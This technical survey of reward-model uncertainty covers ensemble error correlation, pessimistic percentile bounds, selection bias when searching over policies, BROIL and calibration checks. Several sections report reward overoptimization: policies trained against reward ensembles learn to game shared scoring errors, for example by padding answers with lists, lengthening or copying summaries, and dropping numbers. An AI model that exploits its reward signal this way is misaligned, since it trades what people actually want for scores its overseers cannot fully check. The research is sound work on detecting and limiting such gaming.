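The percentile is right only at ρ = 0.5 because that is the correlation between the errors of two draws from an exact posterior. Given the data, the true value and every draw are independent samples from one distribution, with variance v. A draw's error, meaning its difference from the true value, has variance 2v. The errors of two draws have covariance v because both contain the same true value, so their correlation is v/(2v) = 0.5.

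A million exact posterior draws have an effective number of only two. The effective number measures how accurate the average is, so maximizing it does not necessarily give a calibrated percentile. The percentile is too cautious when ρ is below 0.5 and too optimistic when ρ is above 0.5.

As with any posterior that is too narrow, a stricter α helps little. At ρ = 0.9, an achieved level of 5 percent would require a nominal level of about 1 in 2.5 million.

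### Why the scores alone cannot reveal shared error

The designer would need to know ρ to correct the percentile. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can learn it from the members' scores, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let q be the true quality of each answer, b_j member j's offset for the prompt, and e_j its remaining error, so that the score is q + b_j + e_j. Take any function h of the prompt and answer that averages zero over the candidate answers to each prompt. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h and that every member's error is e_j − h. Then

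(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j

Every score is the same as before, and so is every statistic computed from the scores, including the disagreement. But the error of the ensemble mean has changed by −h. Two situations with different shared errors can therefore produce identical data.

For example, suppose every member gives two extra points to an answer written as a list. The members are right if people value lists that much, but if people don't care, every member scores lists two points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, and more members of the same kind would also give lists two extra points.

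As the table above shows, the designer can see the same disagreement among ensemble members at very different achieved levels. Suppose a large ensemble's scores have a variance of 1 around their mean. The achieved level is 0.2 percent if the shared error has variance 1/3 (ρ = 0.25), and 29 percent if it has variance 9 (ρ = 0.9).

Avoiding the proof's conclusion requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption that rules out some choices of h. Outside evidence has its own error. If the designer measures quality with a noisy judge, the judge's noise enters every member's apparent error and looks exactly like shared error. For example, if σ² = 1, the true ρ is 0.5 and the judge's independent noise has variance 1, the noise raises the variance from 1 to 2 and the covariance from 0.5 to 1.5, so the measured correlation is 0.75.

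### Fine-tuning from one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the first careful test on language reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They built ensembles from pretrained language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than today's models. They started each member as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, then trained the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. To make the members differ more, they also gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2 for each member.

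To measure an ensemble's errors, Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained the ensemble on part of the data, with labels from this "oracle". The ensemble's disagreement tracked its error only weakly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in error. When they used disagreement to choose which comparisons to ask people about, the resulting models did no better than with random choices.

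Yet the ensembles' averaged predictions were well calibrated. When a model gave a summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time. Both findings can hold because most of the uncertainty in these predictions came from people, who often disagree about summaries. A designer who checks only the predicted preferences could conclude that a reward ensemble is calibrated, even though its spread is a poor indicator of where the rewards are wrong. The oracle was also a reward model, so the test could miss any error that the oracle shared with the ensemble.

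Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They noted that a similar method had helped in about three quarters of robotics and Atari tasks in earlier work.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion in 2023. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

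Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to choose among sampled summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

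Pretraining the members differently more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors, but a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons also favoured ensembles over single models. The choice of aggregation rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, even though Eisenstein and colleagues had put the members on a common offset.

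### Mistakes that all members approve

Even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining, the members made the same mistakes on some features. After reinforcement learning against a reward ensemble, the share of a chat assistant's answers in list format rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error. Policies trained on the individual members changed in the same ways.

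If lists are equally common among preferred and rejected answers, the data contain little evidence that people like them. A posterior with a broad prior would include some reward functions that favour lists and others that penalise them, so its 5th percentile would fall as lists became more common. The networks instead extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can express uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

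The correlation ρ therefore varies between kinds of answer. It may be moderate on ordinary answers and close to 1 on answers full of lists. An average ρ measured on ordinary answers would be of little use for interpreting the percentile for a policy that writes lists.

### Nine judges from seven families

Newer models from competing companies might make more independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labeled, each model judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the label most people chose.

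The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges among the nine was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that the majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges had the same individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently.

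Some of this correlation comes from the items, because a sentence pair that confuses people may confuse every model too. Kohli's simulation accounted for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed. The grouping explained only 7 percent of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5 percent with ten. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature each left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two answers, it was 1.99.

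An effective number near two doesn't by itself make a percentile unreliable, since exact posterior draws have the same figure. If the errors were normal and the scores continuous, a correlation of 0.391 would make the 5th percentile of a large ensemble too cautious, with an achieved level of about 2 percent. But the judges' errors don't fit the normal model well. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent if the errors were independent. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, so using the lowest of their scores gives no protection on those items.

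### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the chance of joint failure

Taking the minimum score across ensemble members catches an overrated answer unless every member overrates it. A designer who relies on the minimum therefore needs to know how often all members fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine this rate when there are three or more members.

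| | No model wrong | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Case 2 | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |

If each model is equally likely to be among those that err, any two models are both wrong on 25 percent of questions in both cases. Independent errors would give the same rate, so all pairwise correlations are zero and the effective number is three. But all three models fail together on a quarter of questions in the second case and never in the first.

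Chen also describes a more realistic pattern, in which all models fail together on a small share π of questions and each fails independently with some probability on the rest. If π is 5 percent and the independent failure rate is 20 percent, the correlation between two models is only 0.17, and nine models have an effective number of 3.9. Yet all nine fail on 5 percent of questions, and adding more models can't reduce that. Similarly, if all members of a reward ensemble badly overrate the same 5 percent of answers, the bound fails on those answers however strict α is.

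To test whether current models behave this way, Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A model based on the normal distribution predicted 2.1 percent when fitted to the average pairwise correlation, and 2.3 percent when it used a separate correlation for every pair. It was accurate for pairs by construction, but its error grew with the number of AI models considered together. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures, and Chen estimates that the true rate is between 1.7 and 3.4 times the 2.1 percent prediction.

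The question format also mattered. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the models almost never all failed when they chose among listed answers, because in a broad pool some model usually guesses right. When 18 models had to write their own answers to 79 of the same questions, all of them failed on 10. These models were answering questions rather than scoring answers, so the percentages don't carry over to reward models, but the three-model example still applies because it holds for errors of any kind.

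Afrin and Shihab examined reward models themselves, in a preprint from August 2026. Panels of four models had an effective number of independent members of about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. Under the normal model, the nominal 5 percent quantile of a large ensemble with that correlation would have an achieved level of about 7 percent. They measured errors against another learned judge, whose own noise would inflate the correlation, so the true correlation could be lower.

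In a separate test, ensembles of five chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of problems and choosing by the minimum for 10.8 percent, a difference well within chance. Both figures are low because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems per attempt. Averaging five members was still worthwhile because the score overstated an answer's quality less than it did with one member, but using the minimum instead of the mean added no measurable benefit.

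### Forcing members to differ

Designers have tried several ways to make ensemble members less alike. Changing the random seed before pretraining has the clearest benefit, but its effect depends on the task. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments on factual summaries, it made little difference whether members shared their pretraining, probably because every member led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing less. Separate pretraining also requires repeating the most compute-intensive stage of training for each member.

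Giving members different data takes less compute. Gleave and Irving weighted the data randomly for each member, which slightly raised the correlation between disagreement and error, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Reweighting one dataset imitates the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons. But if the people who made the comparisons all favoured long summaries when in a hurry, every reweighted version would reflect that preference.

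In Kohli's experiment, using judges from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. Two judges from the same model family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher on average than two from different families, and the three pairs with the highest correlations were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

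Combining different models can also reduce accuracy. Chen tested every possible trio from 15 models and found that, on a hard set of questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Among six models of similar accuracy, variety did help. Three different models, with an error correlation of 0.42, beat three samples from the best single model, with a correlation of 0.80, by 2.7 points on average. On competition mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

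A diversity penalty rewards members during training for differing from one another. Wild and colleagues use one that makes members repel each other. They prove that their method reaches the single best solution to its objective as the number of members and the training time grow without limit. That solution balances fitting the data against staying close to the reference distribution, so its spread depends on λ and on how the designer measures distance. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports that ensembling schemes with such guarantees have not beaten ordinary ensembles in practice.

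A penalty that increases disagreement among ensemble members can change how often a percentile bound fails, an effect that accuracy tests don't show. Suppose a large ensemble has a shared error with variance 3 and disagreement with variance 1. The correlation ρ between members' errors is then 0.75, and the nominal 5 percent bound fails 17 percent of the time. If the penalty doubles the standard deviation of the disagreement without changing the shared error, ρ falls to 0.43 and the failure rate to 3 percent. The penalty adds no information about what people want. It only widens the spread, which the designer could have done by multiplying it by two.

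To choose the right strength for the penalty, the designer would need to know the size of the shared error, which they can't work out from the scores. If the penalty widens the spread equally for every policy, it lowers all their bounds by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. A policy that fills its answers with lists would move down the ranking only if some members learned to score lists lower than the others do.

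## What happens when a policy is chosen for its high quantile

A designer who can compute a bound for any policy will naturally search for the policy with the highest one. If some bounds are too high by mistake, the search tends to select policies with those bounds. A bound that fails 5 percent of the time for a policy fixed in advance can therefore fail far more often for the policy the search selects.

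### The highest of many bounds

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect for ordinary estimates. In its simplest example, three options have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option gets 0.85 less than they expected, on average. With 30 options, this average disappointment grows to about two standard deviations (Muehlhauser, 2011, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*).

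Differences between the options' true values reduce the disappointment, but slowly. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

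Choosing by a lower bound instead of an estimate does not remove the problem. Suppose K policies have the same true return, and their estimated returns have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The designer computes each policy's 95 percent lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus 1.645σ, and picks the policy with the highest bound. That bound exceeds the true return if any of the K bounds does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ᴷ.

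| Policies searched | Highest bound is above the true return | Average highest bound minus true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −1.64σ |
| 3 | 14% | −0.80σ |
| 10 | 40% | −0.11σ |
| 30 | 79% | +0.40σ |
| 100 | 99.4% | +0.86σ |

To bring the failure rate for 100 policies back to 5 percent, the designer would have to subtract 3.28σ, which corresponds to a nominal level of about 0.05 percent. The right level depends on how many policies the search has examined.

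The errors in real policies' estimated returns aren't independent, because every return depends on the same inferred reward weights. This limits the damage when there are few weights, but the damage can still be large. Suppose there are eight weights with equal, independent normal errors, the prior is flat, and the designer can choose any policy whose feature counts form a vector of Euclidean length 1. If the true weights are all zero, every policy has a true return of zero, but the highest 5th-percentile bound is above zero 95 percent of the time.

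The looser bound from a confidence region for the weights avoids this problem, because it covers every policy at once however the designer searches.

### Why an exact posterior survives the search

If the posterior is exact, the designer does not need to correct for the number of policies, because the proof of average coverage holds even when the demonstrations determine which policy the designer picks.

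With 100 equally good policies, the correct prior gives them all the same true return. If that return is unknown and has a flat prior, the posterior pools the 100 estimates. Every policy then gets the same lower bound, the average estimate minus 0.16σ, including the policy with the luckiest error. The true return falls below this bound 5 percent of the time.

When policies' true returns differ, the posterior shrinks each estimate part of the way towards the average. Suppose the true returns and the estimation errors are both normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The highest of 100 estimates is then, on average, 3.5σ above the average policy. The posterior mean for that policy is half as far above, about 1.8σ, which matches its true return on average.

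The correction depends on an accurate prior. If the prior is flatter than the true distribution of returns, part of the selection bias remains. The table gives failure rates at a nominal 5 percent when the true returns have standard deviation σ but the designer assumes something else.

| Assumed standard deviation of true returns | Failure rate, policy picked at random | Failure rate, highest bound of 100 |
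|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 19% | 0.7% |
| σ (correct) | 5% | 5% |
| 2σ | 3.7% | 29% |
| 3σ | 4.2% | 42% |
| Unlimited (no shrinkage) | 5% | 56% |

With an assumed 2σ, the bound is slightly too cautious for a random policy but fails 29 percent of the time for the chosen one. A designer who tested the bounds on randomly picked policies would find nothing wrong with them. A prior that is too narrow has the opposite effect, because it pulls the highest estimate too far down.

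Designers can sometimes use the estimates themselves to work out how much to shrink them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistical modelling blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis for this problem. This method uses the spread of the estimates to help infer the spread of the true values. If the estimates for 100 policies vary no more than their errors would explain, the policies are probably about equally good.

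Shrinkage works only if the designer knows how large the errors are. Suppose the 100 policies are equally good but the designer believes the errors are half their real size. The designer then attributes three quarters of the variance in the estimates to real differences between policies and shrinks each estimate by only a quarter. The highest bound exceeds the true return almost every time, by about 1.2σ on average. An overconfident posterior therefore makes the bounds too tight and also leads the designer to shrink the estimates too little.

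Picking the policy with the highest estimated percentile can overstate that percentile when the estimates come from few posterior draws, even if the posterior is exact. Suppose a designer has 100 draws and 100 equally good policies whose returns vary independently under the posterior. The designer takes each policy's fifth-lowest return as its 5th percentile and picks the policy with the highest value. On average, that value is at about the chosen policy's 12th percentile. With 10,000 draws, it is at about the 5.5th. Re-estimating the chosen policy's 5th percentile on fresh draws removes this bias but doesn't correct errors in the posterior.

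### Optimising the mean and the tail together

The search can also be part of the training objective. BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), a 2020 method, maximises λ times the mean return plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR. Brown, Niekum and Petrik chose CVaR partly because finding the policy with the highest VaR is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Optimising CVaR can be written as a linear program, which computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

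The program's main variables are u(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. For a sampled reward function Rᵢ, the return is the sum of Rᵢ(s, a)·u(s, a), which is linear in u. The program maximises the blended objective over u and the threshold σ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. Its constraints require the visits to each state to match the starting distribution and the transitions from other states. The policy takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u over all actions in s.

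Brown, Niekum and Petrik first tested BROIL on a factory machine with four stages of wear. At each stage the owner can replace parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing, which is usually cheap but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially late in the machine's life. They used 2,000 sampled reward functions and a risk level of 0.01, so the CVaR of any policy was the average of just 20 draws. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced anything. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes at the two stages before it. Policies for intermediate values of λ gave up a little mean return for a large gain in CVaR.

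In a second test, a robot saw one demonstration in a small grid and had to decide whether to cross red cells whose penalty was unclear. BROIL had a better mean and a better tail than two older methods, one optimised for the worst case and the other for the average. But Brown, Niekum and Petrik evaluated all the policies on the posterior and deliberately did not assume a single true reward function. The comparison therefore shows that the optimiser works, but not whether the posterior's tail was right.

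The results of the same experiment also depended on c. At c = 10, one BROIL policy departed from the demonstrator's action in one state, because the likelihood allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. A large c made the policy match every demonstrated action. Brown, Niekum and Petrik warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, since it protects only against the uncertainty in the posterior.

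PG-BROIL, the policy-gradient version of BROIL, works in tasks too large for a linear program. Javed and colleagues evaluated its policies on what the designers wanted. In one task, a robot learned from three comparisons to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In another, a robot arm learned from five comparisons to reach a target, but the recordings never showed the arm entering a region that sometimes lay in the way. The table compares PG-BROIL with a policy trained on the mean reward of the same kind of posterior.

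| | Mean reward only | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of rubbish collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Steps at the arm's target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Steps in the unfamiliar region | 13.5 | 1.7 |

In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while the best other method scored 1.7. The mean reward function rewarded hitting the opponent but did not account for the risk of being hit.

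These gains are substantial, and in the arm task the reason is clear. The posterior weight on the unfamiliar region ranged from −1 to +1 with a positive mean, so a policy trained on the mean entered the region and a cautious one avoided it. The researchers had included a feature for that region, so the posterior could represent the uncertainty about it. In the household with two gravel paths, the model had no feature for quiet, so the same optimiser would have chosen the noisy path at any α.

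Javed and colleagues also report that the best λ was 0.8 for the rubbish task and 0.3 for Boxing. A designer who can't observe R* can't choose λ by checking which value scores best under R*. In a navigation task, training on the tail alone (λ = 0) was unstable, so the resulting policy had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2.

The navigation task also shows that a tail criterion can be less sensitive than the mean to a wrong probability. Entering a grey patch was worth −500 with probability 5 percent, −40 with probability 5 percent, and 0, 40 or 50 otherwise, for an average of +5. Moving one percentage point of probability from +50 to −500 makes the average negative, so a risk-neutral robot's decision depends on that probability being almost exactly right. With α = 0.05, the CVaR of entering the patch is −40 even if the −500 outcome has no probability, so the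 CVaR criterion counts against entering whatever probability the designer gives to the worst outcome.

### How overstatement grows with the search

Language-model designers often search by sampling K answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest ensemble score. Afrin and Shihab bound how much that score overstates the answer's true quality:

average overstatement ≤ b̄ + √( 2v · ln K )

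Here b̄ is the ensemble's average offset for the prompt. The theorem assumes that the rest of the error in the ensemble's score averages zero over the distribution the answers are drawn from, and that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The designer must also fix the members' weights before the search. The errors of different answers need not be independent.

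The proof starts from the fact that, for any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error. Taking averages and then logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln K)/t + tv/2. This expression is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), which gives the square root in the bound.

If all errors are normal and each member's error has variance 1, v is 1 for a single reward model. It is 0.6 for the mean of five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and it can't fall below 0.5 however many such members the designer adds. With 100 answers and no offset, the bound is 3.0 for one model, 2.4 for five and 2.1 for an unlimited number. Searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises each bound by 41 percent. Averaging lowers the bound at every K, but overstatement can keep growing with K, and a fixed safety margin will eventually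 be too small.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, the chosen answer's quality is at most 2√(2v · ln K) below that of the best available answer. In simulations with normal errors, across 120 combinations of settings, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of its bound. The average loss of quality never exceeded 12 percent of its bound, so that bound was very loose.

The basic theorem doesn't cover two common practices. One is taking the minimum across members, which is not a weighted average with fixed weights. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab can extend the bound to such a search only if the errors still average zero given everything seen so far. That condition fails if training moves towards a kind of answer that every member overrates.

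### Six ways to combine five judges

The earlier comparison of the mean and the minimum on school mathematics problems also covered four other rules. The problems came from GSM8K, whose answers a computer can check, and the language model SmolLM2-360M wrote 32 answers to each. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible panels from five reward models, used 200 problems to fit and check the methods, and tested them on another 120. The table gives the share of test problems for which each rule, using all five reward models, chose a correct answer.

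| Rule | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models errors that judges share | 9.2% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights based on the errors' covariance | 10.8% |

None of the five alternatives differed from the mean by more than chance could explain. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 percent of the test problems, but even the best rules failed to pick a correct answer for most of those problems.

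Using more models reduced overstatement and improved the choice of answer. Selecting with panels of five models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting with a single model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. After constant offsets were removed, a panel's minimum score overstated how good the chosen answer was by more than its mean score did.

The audit is a preprint with one task and a weak generator, so it can't rule out a useful difference between rules with a stronger generator. It also used 32 answers per problem, so it provides little evidence about searches over thousands of answers.

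### Searches over thousands of answers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, searched much harder and found a clear benefit from pessimism. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used it to label pairs of answers. In one version, they randomly flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, and used them to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt.

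The experiment compared the mean with the minimum and with a variance penalty (the mean minus half the variance across members). Without label noise, all three rules chose answers that the large model scored about 30 percent higher than those chosen by a single small model. With noise, the gain was about 75 percent, but the true reward of the answers chosen by the mean began to fall as the search got larger. It did not fall for the minimum or the variance penalty.

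In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model eliminated it without a visible loss in performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and it noticeably reduced the final reward.

These results seem to conflict with those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that the minimum was generally worse than the mean when choosing among 16 summaries. The number of answers could explain part of the difference. Suppose each of five members badly overrates one answer in 1,000, independently of the others. With 16 answers, the chance that any member makes such an error is about 8 percent. With 12,500, about 60 answers would be badly overrated by at least one member. A large enough error by one member can raise an answer's mean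 above all the others, but it leaves the minimum unchanged.

The labels may explain another part of the result. The labels in Coste and colleagues' experiment contained random mistakes but no systematic ones, because the model that produced them also defined the true reward. Human comparisons can contain biases that every ensemble member learns, and taking the minimum across members does not protect against them. The experiment is good evidence that pessimism stops an intensive search from exploiting one member's mistakes, but it did not test pessimism against biases in the labels.

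### Averaging without pessimism

Some of the benefit people attribute to cautious ensembles comes from averaging alone. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied training new policies from scratch on a frozen learned reward function. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved that policy but made the new policies worse. The paper suggests that the comparisons then covered mostly good behaviour, so the reward function gave poor guidance to an untrained policy.

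Another experiment used a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the rewards there. With a single reward network, many new policies did much worse than the originals, and some earned almost nothing. With an ensemble of five, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

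The ensemble used the mean of its members' rewards. A single network sometimes gave an unvisited state a falsely high reward, and averaging reduced these errors. If the errors were independent and normal, averaging five networks would reduce the highest false reward among 100 states from 2.5 standard deviations to 1.1. The result supports using ensembles in a world with few states, but the experiment didn't test a minimum or a low percentile.

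### Penalising change where the reward is uncertain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use uncertainty to control how far a policy moves from a reference model π₀. Ordinary fine-tuning subtracts a penalty for moving away. Their version multiplies the penalty for each answer by the variance σ² of its estimated reward r̂. Under a related constraint, the best policy gives an answer y to prompt x the probability

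π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / (β · σ²(x, y)) )

where β sets the overall strength of the penalty. They prove that a simplified version of the method is no more likely than its standard counterpart to end up worse than the reference model. The proof assumes that reward errors are normal with mean zero, that they are independent across answers, and that their variances are known.

To test the method, they fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 with rewards from an ensemble of ten models. They trained 80 policies with the standard method and 80 with the new one, then scored them with a larger reward model. With the standard method, 29 percent of policies scored below the reference model, compared with 5 percent with the new one. The average score hardly changed, but the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. If the scores were normally distributed, the smaller variance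 would explain most of the improvement.

Six other experiments used language models that gave each answer a range of scores. The share of policies below the reference fell in all six, from 36 to 7 percent in one but only from 48 to 41 percent in another. Banerjee and colleagues drew the training reward at random from each answer's range and defined the true reward as the midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero and had exactly the stated variance, but a real designer can't assume this calibration.

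An ensemble's variance leaves out any error its members share. This can do harm here, because the penalty is weakest on answers that the members overrate together. Suppose all ten members score lists two points too high, and β is 4. If their variance on a list is 1, the extra points multiply its probability by about 1.6 before normalisation. If they agree more closely, with a variance of 0.1, the same two points multiply it by about 150.

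## Checking and correcting the stated level

A designer would have to compare many 5 percent bounds with the returns under R* to measure how often they fail, but nobody observes R*. Every practical check therefore uses a stand-in for R*, such as a simulated reward function, a game score, people's answers to new comparisons or a second judge. The check can't detect errors that the stand-in shares with the distribution over reward functions.

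### Simulated reward functions

Simulation-based calibration, the rank test from the Stan guide, draws true reward functions from the prior and simulates demonstrations for each. The rank is the number of posterior draws that give the policy a lower return than the true reward function does. If the software is correct, every rank is equally likely. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* for any single number that depends on the unknowns, so the designer can test the return directly instead of each reward weight.

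A single simulated truth can mislead. In one of their examples the true value is 0, the prior and the measurement error both have variance 1, and the reading happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, which puts the truth 1.5 standard deviations away. If a programming mistake sets both variances to 10, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 2.2, and the faulty program seems to recover the truth better than the correct one. (The paper prints the two posterior variances, 0.5 and 5, as standard deviations.)

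The shape of the rank histogram over many simulations shows how the posterior is wrong. A hump in the middle means the posterior is too wide, and peaks at both ends mean it is too narrow. If the posterior overstates returns, the true return falls below most of the draws and low ranks become too common. Correlated draws also produce peaks at both ends, so a designer has to thin a slowly mixing Markov chain, like the one in Bayesian REX, before running the test.

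Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per histogram bar. With 19 draws per simulation, the histogram has 20 bars and needs about 400 simulations. If the sampler is correct, the true return would fall below all 19 draws in about 20 of the 400 simulations, and rarely in more than 32. If the posterior has only three quarters of the correct spread, this would happen about 39 times. Bayesian REX takes five minutes per run on a laptop, so 400 simulations would take about a day and a half. Methods that solve a large decision problem for every sample are far too slow for this test.

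Talts and colleagues stress that the procedure checks only the computation. It does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to include the truth. The household robot's model, which had a weight for gravel but none for quiet, would pass because every simulated person would care only about gravel.

A designer can make the test harder by simulating from one model and fitting another. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) uses how far the ranks depart from uniform to compare how well different models perform under a known mismatch. In the lawn example, the designer could simulate people with rationality c₀ and fit a model that assumes 5c₀. The true return would then fall below the 5 percent bound in about 23 percent of simulations. This method measures the effects of only those mistakes the designer thinks to simulate.

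Real data with known answers would be a stronger test. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) checked ranks on 1,000 pairs of observations and true parameter values. On a task with normal distributions, posteriors trained only on simulations failed the check, while methods that also learned from enough calibration pairs had nearly uniform ranks. On wind tunnel data, every method had uneven ranks, even with 1,000 calibration pairs.

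The nearest equivalent in reward learning would be to give people a reward function, for instance by paying them according to a published score, and record how they act. This would test the model of the demonstrator on real behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the hypothesis space contains what people want when nobody is paying them.

### Counting failures

A more direct check is to count how often a bound fails on tasks with known reward functions, as Brown and Niekum did with 200 grid worlds. The count can be convincing only if there are many tasks. If the true level is 5 percent, ten or more failures in 100 tasks occur about 3 percent of the time, so ten failures would be good evidence that the true level is higher. The table shows how often this threshold would detect a true level above 5 percent, and compares it with a similar threshold for 500 tasks.

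| Achieved level | Chance of 10 or more failures in 100 | Chance of 35 or more failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 7.5% | 22% | 69% |
| 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 15% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

With 100 tasks, a bound that fails twice as often as stated would pass almost half the time. To be 95 percent confident that the level is at most 5 percent, the designer needs 59 tasks with no failures. A stricter level of 0.05 percent, which would correct a posterior with half the right spread, requires about 6,000.

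The tasks must also be independent. A hundred policies evaluated under one reward posterior are not a hundred independent tests, because an error in the inferred weights affects all of them. Each test needs its own reward function and demonstrations. The test should also include the policy search, because a bound that is slightly cautious for random policies can fail 29 percent of the time for the policy with the highest bound.

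Banks run this kind of test, called backtesting, on their trading losses. Under a framework that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 1996, a bank compares its daily value at risk, set at a 1 percent level, with its actual result on about 250 trading days. Up to four losses beyond the stated figure put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone, where its capital requirement rises most. A bank with an accurate model has an 11 percent chance of leaving the green zone and about a 0.03 percent chance of reaching the red one. If losses actually exceed the stated figure on 2 percent of days rather than 1 percent, the bank still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone.

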